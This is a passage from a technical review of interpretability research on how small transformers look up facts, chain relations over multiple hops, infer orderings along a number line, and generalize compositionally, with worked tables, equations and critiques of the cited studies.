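The lookup circuit uses all three routes between layers. It needs Q-composition because the question mark is the same token in every prompt, K-composition because the commas are also identical tokens, and V-composition because the answer token isn't at the comma. An induction head needs only K-composition, since its query and value come from the tokens at the positions it attends from and to.

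The last of these looks avoidable, but the patches show that the addresses at the commas control the result. The address head could instead write the address at the answer token, which comes after the entity and relation. The answer would then already be in place, as it is for an induction head, and the model wouldn't need a payload head.

One possible reason the model writes at a comma is that the answer's embedding is part of the stream at the answer's own position and might interfere with the match there. Using the second first-layer head also carried no penalty, so training did little to favor a circuit that needs only one. Training the same model with a single first-layer head would show whether it can learn such a circuit.

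The arithmetic for partial matches is the same as in D'Angelo and colleagues' multi-token induction heads, except that those heads match tokens in sequence, while an address is a sum, which doesn't depend on order.

### Why separate directions here and unequal weights there?

Wattenberg and Viégas describe additive matrix binding as writing to "slots", with each matrix defining one place where a model can store data and find it again. The comma in the lookup model has two slots in this sense:

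$$r = \text{comma} + W_{OV}^{\text{address}}(\alpha\,\text{entity} + \beta\,\text{relation}) + W_{OV}^{\text{payload}}\,\text{answer}$$

The slots needn't occupy separate parts of the stream, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, because channels can themselves be in superposition.

The pair-copying model in *Order by Scale* uses unequal weights instead. The two models may differ for several reasons related to their tasks, but these reasons are conjecture.

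Entities and relations come from different vocabularies, so their roles don't need to be marked, unlike those of tokens in a copied pair, where either could come first. The role-specific directions in the address are just directions for different kinds of word.

If the same names can be both entities and answers, a plain sum of all three tokens is identical for "Alice admires Bob" and "Bob admires Alice". With separate slots for the entity and the answer, the question "admires Alice" scores 2 against the first fact's address and 1 against the second's. Two first-layer heads can easily fill separate slots, since each has its own OV matrix.

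Unequal weights could also distinguish these two facts. With weights of 0.5 for the entity, 0.3 for the relation and 0.2 for the answer, the question would score 0.8 against the first fact and 0.5 against the second. But the second layer would retrieve more of Alice than of Bob, so it would have to suppress Alice to return the right answer, a step that separate slots avoid.

Searching by address also favours *equal* weights. Suppose that the address and the question both give the entity a weight of $\alpha$ and the relation a weight of $\beta$, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. A matching entity adds $\alpha^2$ to the score and a matching relation adds $\beta^2$. The right fact's lead over its closest possible rival is the smaller of the two:

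| Weights | Entity match | Relation match | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With a weight of 0.7 on the entity and 0.3 on the relation, a fact about the right entity but the wrong relation is almost as good a match as the right fact. Lookup therefore favors equal weights, whereas pair copying needs unequal ones. Equal weights aren't strictly necessary for lookup, because the embeddings or the QK circuit can rescale the entity and relation parts.

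Two experiments would test these explanations. The first is to draw relations and entities from the same vocabulary, so that "A B" and "B A" are different addresses. A single address head that gave both parts equal weight would then fail, and the model would need some way to mark which token is the relation and which is the entity. The second is to remove a first-layer head and see whether the remaining one starts to use unequal weights or moves the address to the answer token. If a model with both heads still developed unequal weights on the shared vocabulary, the number of available matrices would not explain the difference well.

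In the two-layer model, a fact's address consists of the same words that a question about it will contain. Language models may instead use arbitrary shared identifiers, as Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023).

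## How do small models chain one relation to the next?

The fact-lookup model answers each question with one search. Chaining takes a second search, which starts from the bridge entity the first one found. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to do this and tracked it during training as it went from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. It learned to do one search per layer, although theorists had already described an algorithm that needs far fewer layers for long chains.

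### A task with two hops and four distractions

Each input contains five chains, such as A→B, B→C, where A is the source, B is the bridge and C is the end. The last token repeats one of the sources, and the model has to predict the end of that source's chain. Each fact is written as two entities in a row, with no token for the arrow. Facts from different chains can interleave, but within a chain the first fact always comes before the second.

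Each sequence has 23 tokens: a start marker, five four-token chains, the query and the answer. The entities come from a vocabulary of 30, and Guo and colleagues reassigned them at random for every sequence. The model therefore couldn't memorize any facts and had to read them from the input.

The model had one attention head per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It also had MLPs, but skipping all of them at test time barely changed its accuracy at any stage of training, so the model was effectively attention-only.

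### Guessing comes first

In about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to predict an end entity, but not which one was right. It gave all five about the same probability, whatever the query was.

To do even this, the model has to tell ends from bridges. Both appear as the second token of a fact (the child, in Guo and colleagues' terms), but a bridge also appears as the first token (the parent) of another fact. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and collects them. In the third layer, the query attends equally to all the children. Each child then raises its own logit and lowers the logits of the parents it collected.

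Take the facts A→B, B→C, D→E, E→F, in that order. Suppose each child adds 1 to its own logit and splits a subtraction of 2 equally among the earlier parents:

| Entity | Role | Added as a child | Subtracted as a parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Source | 0 | 4.17 | −4.17 |
| B | Bridge | 1 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| C | End | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Source | 0 | 1.17 | −1.17 |
| E | Bridge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
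| F | End | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C and F tie for first place. The bridges don't cancel exactly, but it's enough that every bridge loses something while the ends lose nothing.

Guo and colleagues measured these effects by applying the logit lens to the third-layer values of end tokens. At step 400, an end token raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered those of earlier bridges by 1.55. It changed the logits of bridges later in the sequence by only −0.02, which is good evidence that the model computed the subtraction from the input rather than memorizing it. The subtraction continued after the model stopped guessing, and had grown to 4.80 by step 2,000.

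In their main account, Guo and colleagues describe the first layer as copying each parent to its child from the guessing stage on, but their attention map for step 400 shows each token attending evenly to everything before it. The map seems more informative here, and guessing doesn't need the copy, because parents and children sit at alternate positions and later heads can distinguish them by position alone.

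### Two searches in a row

At around step 800 the model's accuracy rose abruptly, and it soon became nearly perfect. Guo and colleagues call the algorithm it had learned by then the sequential query mechanism. With the same four facts and the query A, it works like this:

| Position | Token | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | | |
| 2 | B | "child of A" | | |
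| 3 | B | | | |
| 4 | C | "child of B" | | |
| 5 | D | | | |
| 6 | E | "child of D" | | |
| 7 | E | | | |
| 8 | F | "child of E" | | |
| 9 | A (query) | | B | C |

The first two layers work as an ordinary induction circuit. They label each child with its parent, then copy B from position 2 to the query position A. The third layer repeats the lookup from the query position, using B instead of A. B matches the label at position 4, so the model copies C from there and outputs it. The facts about D, E and F never match, so adding more distracting chains makes no difference in principle.

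The third layer's search needs both Q-composition, because the bridge B came from the second layer, and K-composition, because the labels came from the first. It must also distinguish B from the query's own A, or it would search for A and fetch B again. The model appears to do this by keeping A and B in separate directions. Guo and colleagues found that the vectors the heads copy were less similar to the token embeddings than random vectors would be (a cosine below about 0.06 in 256 dimensions). They describe these directions as buffer space. In the terms used earlier, the query position stores A and B by additive matrix binding.

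A token's label also must not come from a different fact. A plain previous-token head would label the B at position 3 with the B before it, and the last search would then split its attention between C and the B at position 3. As with guessing, the model can use the alternating positions to avoid this.

The evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from the logit lens and from attention maps at step 10,000, which show each of the three steps clearly. Activation patching would be a stronger test. One could replace the second layer's output at the query with the output from a run whose query was D. The model should then fetch E instead of B and answer F, even though the query token is still A.

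### Why did the ability appear so suddenly?

To study the jump, Guo and colleagues used their reduced model of the sequential query, which has three parameters, one per layer. They assumed that the token embeddings are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and that every attention score outside the mechanism is zero.

In the first layer, each child gives its parent a score of $\alpha$, so the label has strength

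$$w_1 = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + N}$$

where $N$ stands for the competition from other positions. In the second layer, the query A meets a label that is $w_1$ times A. Their dot product is $w_1$, and the layer multiplies it by $\beta$:

$$w_2 = \frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1} + 2N}$$

The query position now holds $w_2$ times B. In the third layer this meets the label on C, which is $w_1$ times B, so their dot product is $w_1 w_2$, and the layer multiplies it by $\gamma$:

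$$w_3 = \frac{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2} + 2N}$$

Finally, the model adds $30\,w_3$ to the logit of C, while the other logits stay at zero. With a vocabulary of size $V$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{30 w_3}}{e^{30 w_3} + V}$$

The three softmaxes are nested, which makes the result very sensitive to the parameters. Here are some values for $N = 23$ and $V = 30$:

| $\alpha = \beta = \gamma$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Probability of C |
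|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 98% |

So even if the parameters grew at a steady rate, the model would seem to learn almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything at once. In practice, their growth rate varies because each part gets little training signal until the others work. The gradient for $\gamma$ is proportional to $w_1 w_2$, which starts at about 1/1,100 in this example, and the gradient for $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$.

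When Guo and colleagues trained the reduced model, its loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped abruptly as all three parameters jumped together. They had predicted that removing the guessing mechanism would remove the slow phase and leave the jump. They concluded that guessing causes the slow phase and the sequential query causes the jump.

The second conclusion is plausible. The reduced model shows that a sequential query is enough to produce a jump, and in the transformer the attention weights for all three steps also rise at the jump. The first conclusion is only half right. The transformer's loss fell gradually in its first 400 steps, and the reduced model's didn't, so guessing explains the early improvement. But the reduced model also has a long wait before its jump, even without guessing. The lengths of the two waits aren't comparable, because the reduced model used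 plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and the transformer used Adam with a rate of 0.0003. We still don't know whether guessing delays the second algorithm, speeds it up or makes no difference. Finding out would require stopping the transformer from guessing.

### A prediction about Llama 2 7B

Guo and colleagues also used the mechanism to make a prediction about Llama 2 7B, a language model with MLPs. They gave it short passages built from six templates, on topics such as mothers and grandmothers or species, genera and families, and filled in first names and invented terms. With one chain in the prompt, the model usually completed the conclusion correctly. Adding a second chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half, and with up to five chains the model gave the right chain end about the same probability as each wrong one.

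That looks like the small model before its jump. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning caused the same jump in Llama, the model should learn a search that works for any number of distracting chains. They fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The fine-tuned model then gave the right answer a high probability even with four distracting chains.

This prediction could easily have failed, so its success is some evidence. It rules out shortcuts that work only for two chains, such as picking whichever end isn't in the distracting chain. It is much weaker evidence about what happens inside Llama. Equal probabilities show that the model was guessing, but not that it distinguished ends from bridges by cancelling the bridges, and any algorithm that follows the chain would also work with more distractions.

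Three other language models of similar size also did badly with one distraction. With more distractions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave the right end a higher probability than the wrong ones, while OLMo 7B did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that the stronger models are close to the jump, but their partial ability could also have other causes.

### How few layers would be enough?

Even one hop needs two layers in practice. In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position, so a head can't tell which token came after an earlier A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this argument into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*.

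They start from a puzzle about messages. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that says which of them he needs. If only Alice can send a message, it must contain at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob will want. Now write their information as one sequence. For Alice's bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number 2, it is

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;\,?\;\mathbf{0}\;\,0\;\mathbf{1}\;\,?$$

with Alice's bits in bold and a question mark before the one that Bob wants. A model that can do induction will complete the sequence with 0, which is Bob's answer.

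In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average, and each term in it depends on only one token. Alice can add up the terms for her tokens and send Bob the rounded totals, and Bob can then add his own. The length of her message is proportional to $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the embedding dimension and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. The message needs at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. The proof holds for any embedding and any processing of the output, so an MLP after the attention layer wouldn't help. A one-layer model can still solve a short task, as Adhikari's did with three names.

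For two hops, a model can replace the sequential query with what Guo and colleagues call the double induction head, which joins the facts before the question appears. The first layer adds the same labels as before. In the second layer, C attends to the first B, which matches C's label, and copies that token's label, A. This marks C as two steps from A, and the same process marks F as two steps from D. In the third layer, the query A attends directly to C.

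This idea helps more with longer chains, because each layer can join pieces that earlier layers have already joined, so the number of hops can double from one to two, then four, then eight. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, gave such a construction for a task they call $k$-hop induction. For example, the last token in "baebcabebdea" is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", and the most recent "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". Their construction uses one head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension, and needs $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. Querying sequentially, one hop per layer, takes $k + 1$ layers.

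| Hops | Layers for sequential queries | Layers for doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

The construction assumes that queries, keys and values can be arbitrary functions of the residual stream. A real attention-only model can compute them only with linear maps, so the right-hand column is somewhat optimistic for the models discussed here.

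Recurrent networks can't use this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs at least $k$ layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the input length. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens likewise needs at least $k$ of them unless it is very large.

### Does the lower bound still stand?

Probably no transformer can follow long chains with even fewer layers, but the argument rests on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. Sanford and colleagues showed that many machines, each with much less memory than the input takes up, can simulate a transformer by exchanging messages in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. A very shallow transformer for long chains would therefore give a very fast parallel algorithm, which the conjecture rules out.

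The one-versus-two cycle conjecture would rule that out. It states that machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$ to tell whether a graph is one ring of $N$ nodes or two separate rings of $N/2$ nodes. The input lists only each node's neighbours, so the machines have to trace the ring, and the fastest known way is to double the distance traced in every round.

If the conjecture is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. This result applies to models whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. It also requires the chain length to grow as a power of the input length, up to its square root, so it doesn't cover two-hop chains.

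The cycle conjecture appears to be still open. AI systems had settled many problems in theoretical computer science by October 2026, but the conjecture isn't among the titles in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results from an internal OpenAI model up to 7 October.

The conjecture looks hard to prove. According to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025), it is true if and only if some problem solvable with logarithmic memory needs at least logarithmically many rounds. With enough machines, a single round can compute about $\log_2 n$ layers of a Boolean circuit, so proving that a problem needs many rounds would also prove that it needs deep circuits. Complexity theorists have struggled to prove such results for decades.

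### What training finds on longer chains

Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers and 500,000 to five million parameters. They trained each model on a random mixture of tasks from zero to 16 hops, on sequences of 100 tokens. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for up to eight, and six for up to 16, as in the right-hand column of the table. A six-layer model can't take 16 hops if each layer takes only one. The attention maps also closely matched intermediate results of the doubling construction.

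Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, got a different result on a similar task with four interleaved chains. When the model had to output only the last entity of each chain, all 64 transformers Muşat trained, with one to eight layers, failed on chains of three hops. When the model had to output every entity along the way, models with enough layers could learn chains of five hops. Muşat calls this second setup an implicit curriculum, since the early entities are easier and the later ones build on them. In every run, these models learned the first hop first, then the second, and so on.

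These models had MLPs, but Muşat also trained an attention-only model, with 24 layers of one head each, on chains of four hops. It made little progress for the first 450 of its 800 passes through the data. Then an induction circuit appeared abruptly, using the heads in layers 14 and 21. The head in layer 22 soon added the second hop by reusing that circuit, and the heads in layers 23 and 24 added the third and fourth. The four hops therefore used five heads, the number a sequential query requires, although the full circuit also had several parallel paths between the same positions.

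Three 12-layer models trained on three hops each used four heads, although three would have been enough. That number also matches the count for sequential queries. But apart from the first head, which linked the two tokens of each pair, the models' circuits were very different, so we can't conclude much from the number.

Muşat also derived a minimum depth, $\log_3(2D)$ layers for $D$ hops, without relying on the cycle conjecture. The derivation assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it then receives all of their information. A position that has information about one stretch of a chain can join it to a stretch on either side, so its information at most triples with each layer. The bound is loose, because it allows a single layer for one hop, and a small model can't do one hop with only one layer.

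### Why might training find the slower algorithm?

In Guo and colleagues' two-hop task, the sequential query and the double induction head both need three layers. They call the double induction head theoretically optimal in the number of layers, and it does need far fewer for long chains. But because the two algorithms are equally deep in this task, the model's choice between them doesn't show that training prefers a deeper circuit to a shallower one.

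The reduced model doesn't explain the choice between the two algorithms either, because the double induction head has nearly the same equations under the same simplifications. C's label of strength $w_1$ matches the embedding of B, which gives $w_2$ as before. C then copies a label of strength $w_1$, so the query's match in the third layer is again $w_1 w_2$. A reduced model of the double induction head should therefore have much the same flat stretch and jump. The clearest evidence for the sequential query is the second-layer attention map, where the query attends to the bridge. In the third layer, the query attends to the right end under both algorithms.

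The sequential query may be easier to learn than the double induction head, though this is conjecture. In the double induction head, C searches for B by its embedding and finds two copies, at positions 2 and 3. Only the one at position 2 carries the label A, so the head has to learn to ignore the other or it loses half its attention. The sequential query searches by label in both hops, and only one position has the right label each time. It also does all its second-layer computation at the query position, where the model gives its answer, whereas the double induction head relies on earlier tokens whose own predictions don't count.

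Whether a model learns longer chains seems to depend a good deal on what the training rewards. Without a curriculum, each extra hop in the reduced model would add another parameter that has to move before the earlier ones get any signal. This may be why Muşat's models failed at three hops while Guo and colleagues' model managed two, though the set-ups differ in other ways too (Muşat's entities, for instance, were random vectors instead of tokens). Rewarding every intermediate entity removes that obstacle. It also requires the model to bring each entity to the query position in turn, which is what a sequential query does.

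Sanford and colleagues' mixture of tasks also rewards short chains, but their setup differs from Muşat's in two ways. Their models had at most six layers, too few to follow the longer chains one hop at a time, while Muşat's circuits formed in models with 12 or 24. Their task also required a separate $k$-hop answer at every position in the sequence, so the model already had to compute the joined pieces that doubling relies on.

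One could separate these explanations by training four-layer and five-layer models on a four-hop task. Both have enough layers for doubling, but only the five-layer model has enough to follow one hop at a time. If the five-layer model learned to go one hop at a time and the four-layer model learned doubling, limited depth would be the main reason for doubling. If both models learned doubling when every position was scored, and neither did when only the last position was scored, the choice of which positions to score would matter more.

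A simpler test for two hops is to put the second fact before the first. A sequential query should still work, since the query comes last and can attend to both facts, but a double induction head would fail, because C can't attend to a B that comes after it. The same prompts would also show more about the fine-tuned Llama than extra distractions do.

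## When does a model infer an order it was never told?

If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and they usually test it by teaching only neighbouring pairs and then asking about distant ones. A transformer could answer by chaining, looking up each fact that links the two items in turn. It could also give every item a number and compare the two numbers, which takes one step however far apart the items are.

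*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers* (Geerts, Clopath and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small attention-only model infers the order in some training set-ups and not in others. The model had two layers with eight heads each and no layer normalization. The items were seven images of handwritten characters, ranked from A (highest) to G (lowest). Two images side by side formed one token, and the next token gave their label, +1 if the first image ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. The model had to supply the label for the last pair, which during training was always two neighbours in the ranking.

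### One fixed order

In the first set-up, the seven images kept the same order throughout training, and the other pairs in the input were unrelated to that order, so the model had to store it in its weights. The model then scored above chance at every distance and did better on distant pairs than on close ones. Ten runs from different random seeds gave the same pattern.

Numbers from 3 for A down to −3 for G are enough to do this, with the answer given by

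$$f(x, y) = r_x - r_y$$

Neighbours differ by one, so the formula fits every training pair. For B and E, it gives 2 − (−1) = 3, although no training example compared them. The calculation doesn't involve C or D.

Distant pairs are easier because noise is less likely to reverse a large difference. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a simple formula. If neighbours differ by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the difference has the right sign about 63% of the time for neighbours, 84% at a distance of three and 98% at a distance of six. Chaining would make distant pairs harder. If each step worked 90% of the time, three steps would all work 73% of the time, and six only 53%.

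Geerts and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the model's final vectors for all possible pairs, to find the directions along which those vectors vary most. The first component explained about 41% of the variance and arranged the pairs roughly by signed distance, with neighbours near the middle and A–G and G–A at opposite ends. The second explained about 11% and seemed to reflect which image came second.

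The architecture makes a number line easy to learn. With no MLPs or layer normalization, the direct path from the last pair to the output is linear, so it can only add a score for the first image to a score for the second. Attention heads could add corrections for particular pairs, but the training task doesn't require them.

A sum of scores still doesn't guarantee the right order. Take the numbers above, add 5 to the first-position scores of A, C, E and G, and subtract 5 from the second-position scores of B, D and F. The answers for neighbours don't change, because the two edits either cancel or don't apply. But C against A is now −2 + 5 = 3, which puts C above A. A preference for small weights rules out this solution, and Geerts and colleagues, building on *A mathematical theory of relational generalization*, attribute transitivity to such a preference. The preference has to act on the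 right weights, though, because the same theory covers networks in which keeping the *hidden* weights small produces a local code that isn't transitive.

### A new order in every input

In the second set-up, Geerts and colleagues shuffled the order for every sequence. The input listed all six neighbouring pairs, each written both ways round and with its label, and the last pair repeated one of these twelve. The loss fell abruptly after about 12,000 training steps, and the model then did well on neighbouring pairs. It performed at chance on other pairs unless they included A or G.

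A model doesn't need inference to place the end items, A and G. A comes first in only one labelled pair, A–B, which has the label +1, while B comes first in two, B–A and B–C, whose labels cancel. A head that averages the labels of all the pairs starting with a given item would therefore get +1 for A, −1 for G and 0 for everything in between.

This makes an overall score misleading. Nine of the 15 non-adjacent pairs include an end item, so a model that recognized only the ends could get 80% right by guessing on the other six. The psychologists Bryant and Trabasso faced the same problem when they tested children. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, they used five items instead of three so that they could ask about B and D, the only non-adjacent pair without an end item.

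The attention patterns look like an induction circuit, which here finds the pair that matches the question and copies its label. When the question is B against D, no pair matches, so there is no label to copy. Adding MLPs or more layers didn't help.

The first principal component explained about 73% of the variance in this model, far more than in the model that had learned the order. It separated the positive training pairs from the negative ones, but neither of the first two components separated F–D from D–F. A dominant direction is therefore evidence of a number line only if the untrained pairs also fall in order along it.

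### The odd case of head 4

Geerts and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct token in the context minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. Head 4 had a low induction strength, but removing it reduced accuracy substantially, while removing any other single head made little difference. When they removed all the heads except head 4 and one other, accuracy depended closely on the other head's induction strength. (One figure caption has head 0 instead of head 4, apparently by mistake.) They suggest that head 4 routes essential information while the other heads do the matching.

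Removing head 4 may lower accuracy only because the head shifts the model's output by a constant. The heads were removed by setting their outputs to zero, and the model's answer is the sign of a single number. Suppose the other heads together produce 1.5 for a positive answer and 0.5 for a negative one, and head 4 always subtracts 1. Without head 4, every answer would be positive and half would be wrong. Replacing the head's output with its average across inputs would distinguish this explanation from one in which the head's output depends on the input.

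### Two changes that produce inference from context

When training included questions about non-adjacent pairs, the model learned to place interior items correctly in orders it had never seen, although this took longer than learning neighbours and end items. It didn't do better on distant pairs. The result shows that two attention layers can infer the relation from context. Because training included these distances, it doesn't show that they would do so after training only on neighbours.

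The other change is to pretrain the model on linear regression. Each pretraining sequence contained 12 noisy examples of a hidden linear rule, $y = Wx$, with its own $W$. Geerts and colleagues then gave the model the ordering task without further training. It inferred the order, did better on distant pairs and on end items, and had formed no induction circuit. The first two components explained 72% and 9.3% of the variance.

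This works because a linear rule fitted to the 12 labelled pairs has to give each image a number. Geerts and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers trained on regression learn to perform gradient descent as they process the input, correcting a fitted rule in steps. To see what this would do here, start every item at zero. At each step, take every pair of neighbours whose gap is less than 1, and move the two items apart by half the shortfall each:

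| Steps | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 | −1 |
| Many | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The first step finds only the end items, just as averaging the labels does. Each later step extends the order inwards by one place. If each of the model's two layers performed one step, the model would still be at chance on C against E, so that pair would be a good test for the algorithm. A learned circuit could well be more efficient than this algorithm, and the absence of induction heads doesn't show what replaced them.

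### Embeddings on a line

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, looked for the number line in the embeddings. The model has a single layer with two heads and an MLP, so it isn't attention-only. Singh trained it on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of 10, 15 or 20 items.

The model fitted the training pairs almost immediately but generalized to distant pairs only later, as the embeddings moved towards a line. With 15 items, their positions along the line had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ranks, and the model was more confident about distant pairs. With further training, both the accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance along the line declined. Singh's results all come from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on distant pairs, so they show the line at close to its clearest.

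Singh explains the line with a short proof. It assumes that the model computes a score by projecting each embedding onto one fixed direction, that neighbours' scores must differ by at least a certain margin, and that weight decay makes the embeddings as small as this condition allows. Any part of an embedding outside that direction adds length without changing the score, so all the embeddings lie on the line, equally spaced.

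In the trained model, the end items were further out than they would be with equal spacing. Singh attributes this to each having only one neighbour, but the proof already takes that into account and still gives equal spacing. A better explanation is that weight decay trades the fit against the size of the weights instead of enforcing a strict margin. Under that trade-off, the gaps grow towards the ends, much as they do after three steps in the table.

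Singh's models never formed a line without weight decay, but Geerts and colleagues' model generalized with almost none. The MLP may account for the difference, because it can store an answer for each pair and a linear path can't.

Singh also examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with MLPs. The digits 0 to 9 correlated with one of its leading components at about 0.81, and the months at 0.41. Singh interprets the weaker result as a sign that months form a cycle. They may well do so, but 0.41 is little evidence of any order, because random vectors would average about 0.4 with 12 items and a choice of three components.

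### Familiar and reversed facts in language models

Geerts and colleagues also tested full-size language models, including Gemini 2.5 models, on lists that compared the sizes of 20 items. Some lists agreed with real-world knowledge (a whale is larger than a dolphin, which is larger than a goldfish), some reversed it and others shuffled it. The models could answer only yes or no, which left no room for written reasoning. They did better when the lists agreed with real-world knowledge. Geerts and colleagues suggest that in those cases the models were using an order stored in their weights.

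Geerts and colleagues then told the models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. The number line gave better results in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B, and helped most when the facts were reversed or shuffled. They conclude that the wording activates a linear representation the models already have. The comparison is weak evidence, since "a circle from smallest to largest" is a confusing instruction and may have made the models perform worse.

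Russin and colleagues' results also count against the idea that models build a number line from context. They tested language models on invented facts about people's heights and cities' populations, supplied in the prompt, and on familiar subjects such as the populations of countries. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar subjects and fell with distance on the invented facts. Earlier studies had found that accuracy rose with distance for facts given in context too, so the effect may depend on the prompt.

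### Does a number line compose relations?

With a number line, the model can compare B with E without chaining through C and D, because training, or fitting to the context, already combined the facts about neighbours when it set the numbers. The model still needs binding to keep track of which item came first. In the terms used earlier, $r_x - r_y$ is additive matrix binding in which the second role's matrix is the negative of the first's.

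Russin and colleagues found that the same networks could answer from stored ranks, which they call "geometric" inference, and by working through the premises, which they call "algebraic" inference. The networks, four-layer transformers with MLPs, had learned to write out intermediate steps. Erasing the direction that stored the ranks greatly reduced accuracy on the familiar order but left answers after written reasoning largely intact. Removing two heads that read facts from the context did the reverse. The ability to use stored ranks therefore neither gives a model the ability to chain premises nor prevents it from doing so.

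The shortcut also works only for relations that form an order. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so the three differences would each have to be positive, yet going round a loop they always add up to zero. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed what happens when an order contains one such exception. A model that only ranks items gives everything in the loop the same number. To memorize the exception it needs an extra term for each pair:

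$$f(x, y) = r_x - r_y + t_{xy}$$

The extra term applies only to pairs seen in training, so new pairs still depend on the ranks.

One could distinguish a number line from chaining by reversing a fact in the middle of the list, so that D is above C. B is then above C, and D is above both C and E, which doesn't settle whether B is above E. Chaining finds no path between B and E. A number line still puts B above E by one, because the differences from B to C, C to D and D to E are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1.

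## Do learned compositions carry over to combinations never seen in training?

A model that ranks items on a number line can compare pairs it never saw in training, but most relations don't form an order. Other experiments test whether a transformer can combine familiar parts in new ways without an order to rely on. Small transformers often can when the parts are in the input, but often can't when the parts are facts stored in their weights. Most models in these experiments have MLPs, so the results apply to attention-only transformers only where attention combines the parts.

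### Learning a function from one example

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small transformer that reads an example of an invented function and applies the function to new arguments. Each input starts with a question, and definitions follow. A shortened one looks like this:

`A S B | A = red | B = blue | D = pink | B S D = pink blue`

The last definition shows that S swaps its arguments, so the answer is "blue red". In the next input, S might repeat its second argument three times or stand for a colour.

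The model has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which attends to the encoder's output and writes the answer one colour at a time. Each has two layers of eight attention heads. Both also have MLPs, but Tang and colleagues analysed only the attention heads because MLPs had mattered less in earlier work on induction. After training on 10,000 inputs, the model got 94% right on 2,000 new ones, none of which repeated a full combination of colours and functions from training.

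An earlier version of the work, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, gives the algorithm as pseudocode. Here is a simplified form, filled in for the swap:

```
colour_of = {A: red, B: blue, D: pink}
example   = {slot 1: B, slot 3: D}
question  = {slot 1: A, slot 3: B}

for colour in (pink, blue):            # the example's output
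    symbol = symbol with this colour   # D, then B
    slot   = its slot in the example   # 3, then 1
    write colour_of[question[slot]]    # blue, then red
```

Six main heads carry this out (S itself is in slot 2):

| Layer | What the heads do | In the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | Copy each symbol's slot in the question to its other occurrences | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| Encoder 2 | Pass that slot from the symbol to its colour | Red gets 1, blue gets 3 |
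| Encoder 2 | Find the slot in the example for each colour in its output (two heads) | Pink gets 3, blue gets 1 |
| Decoder 1 | Read the example's output in order | Pink, so slot 3 |
| Decoder 2 | Find the colour with that slot in the question and copy it | Blue |

For the second colour of the answer, the decoder moves on to "blue" in the example, retrieves slot 1 and copies "red". The two heads that work on the example fetch the positions of D and S, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model compares these positions. D comes just after S, so D must be in slot 3.

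The final step matches a query to a key, as in the fact-lookup model, but here the query and key contain slots instead of entities and relations. "Blue" has one slot in the example and another in the question, so the model also has to distinguish the two. The heads that write one slot are mostly different from those that write the other, which would let the model do this.

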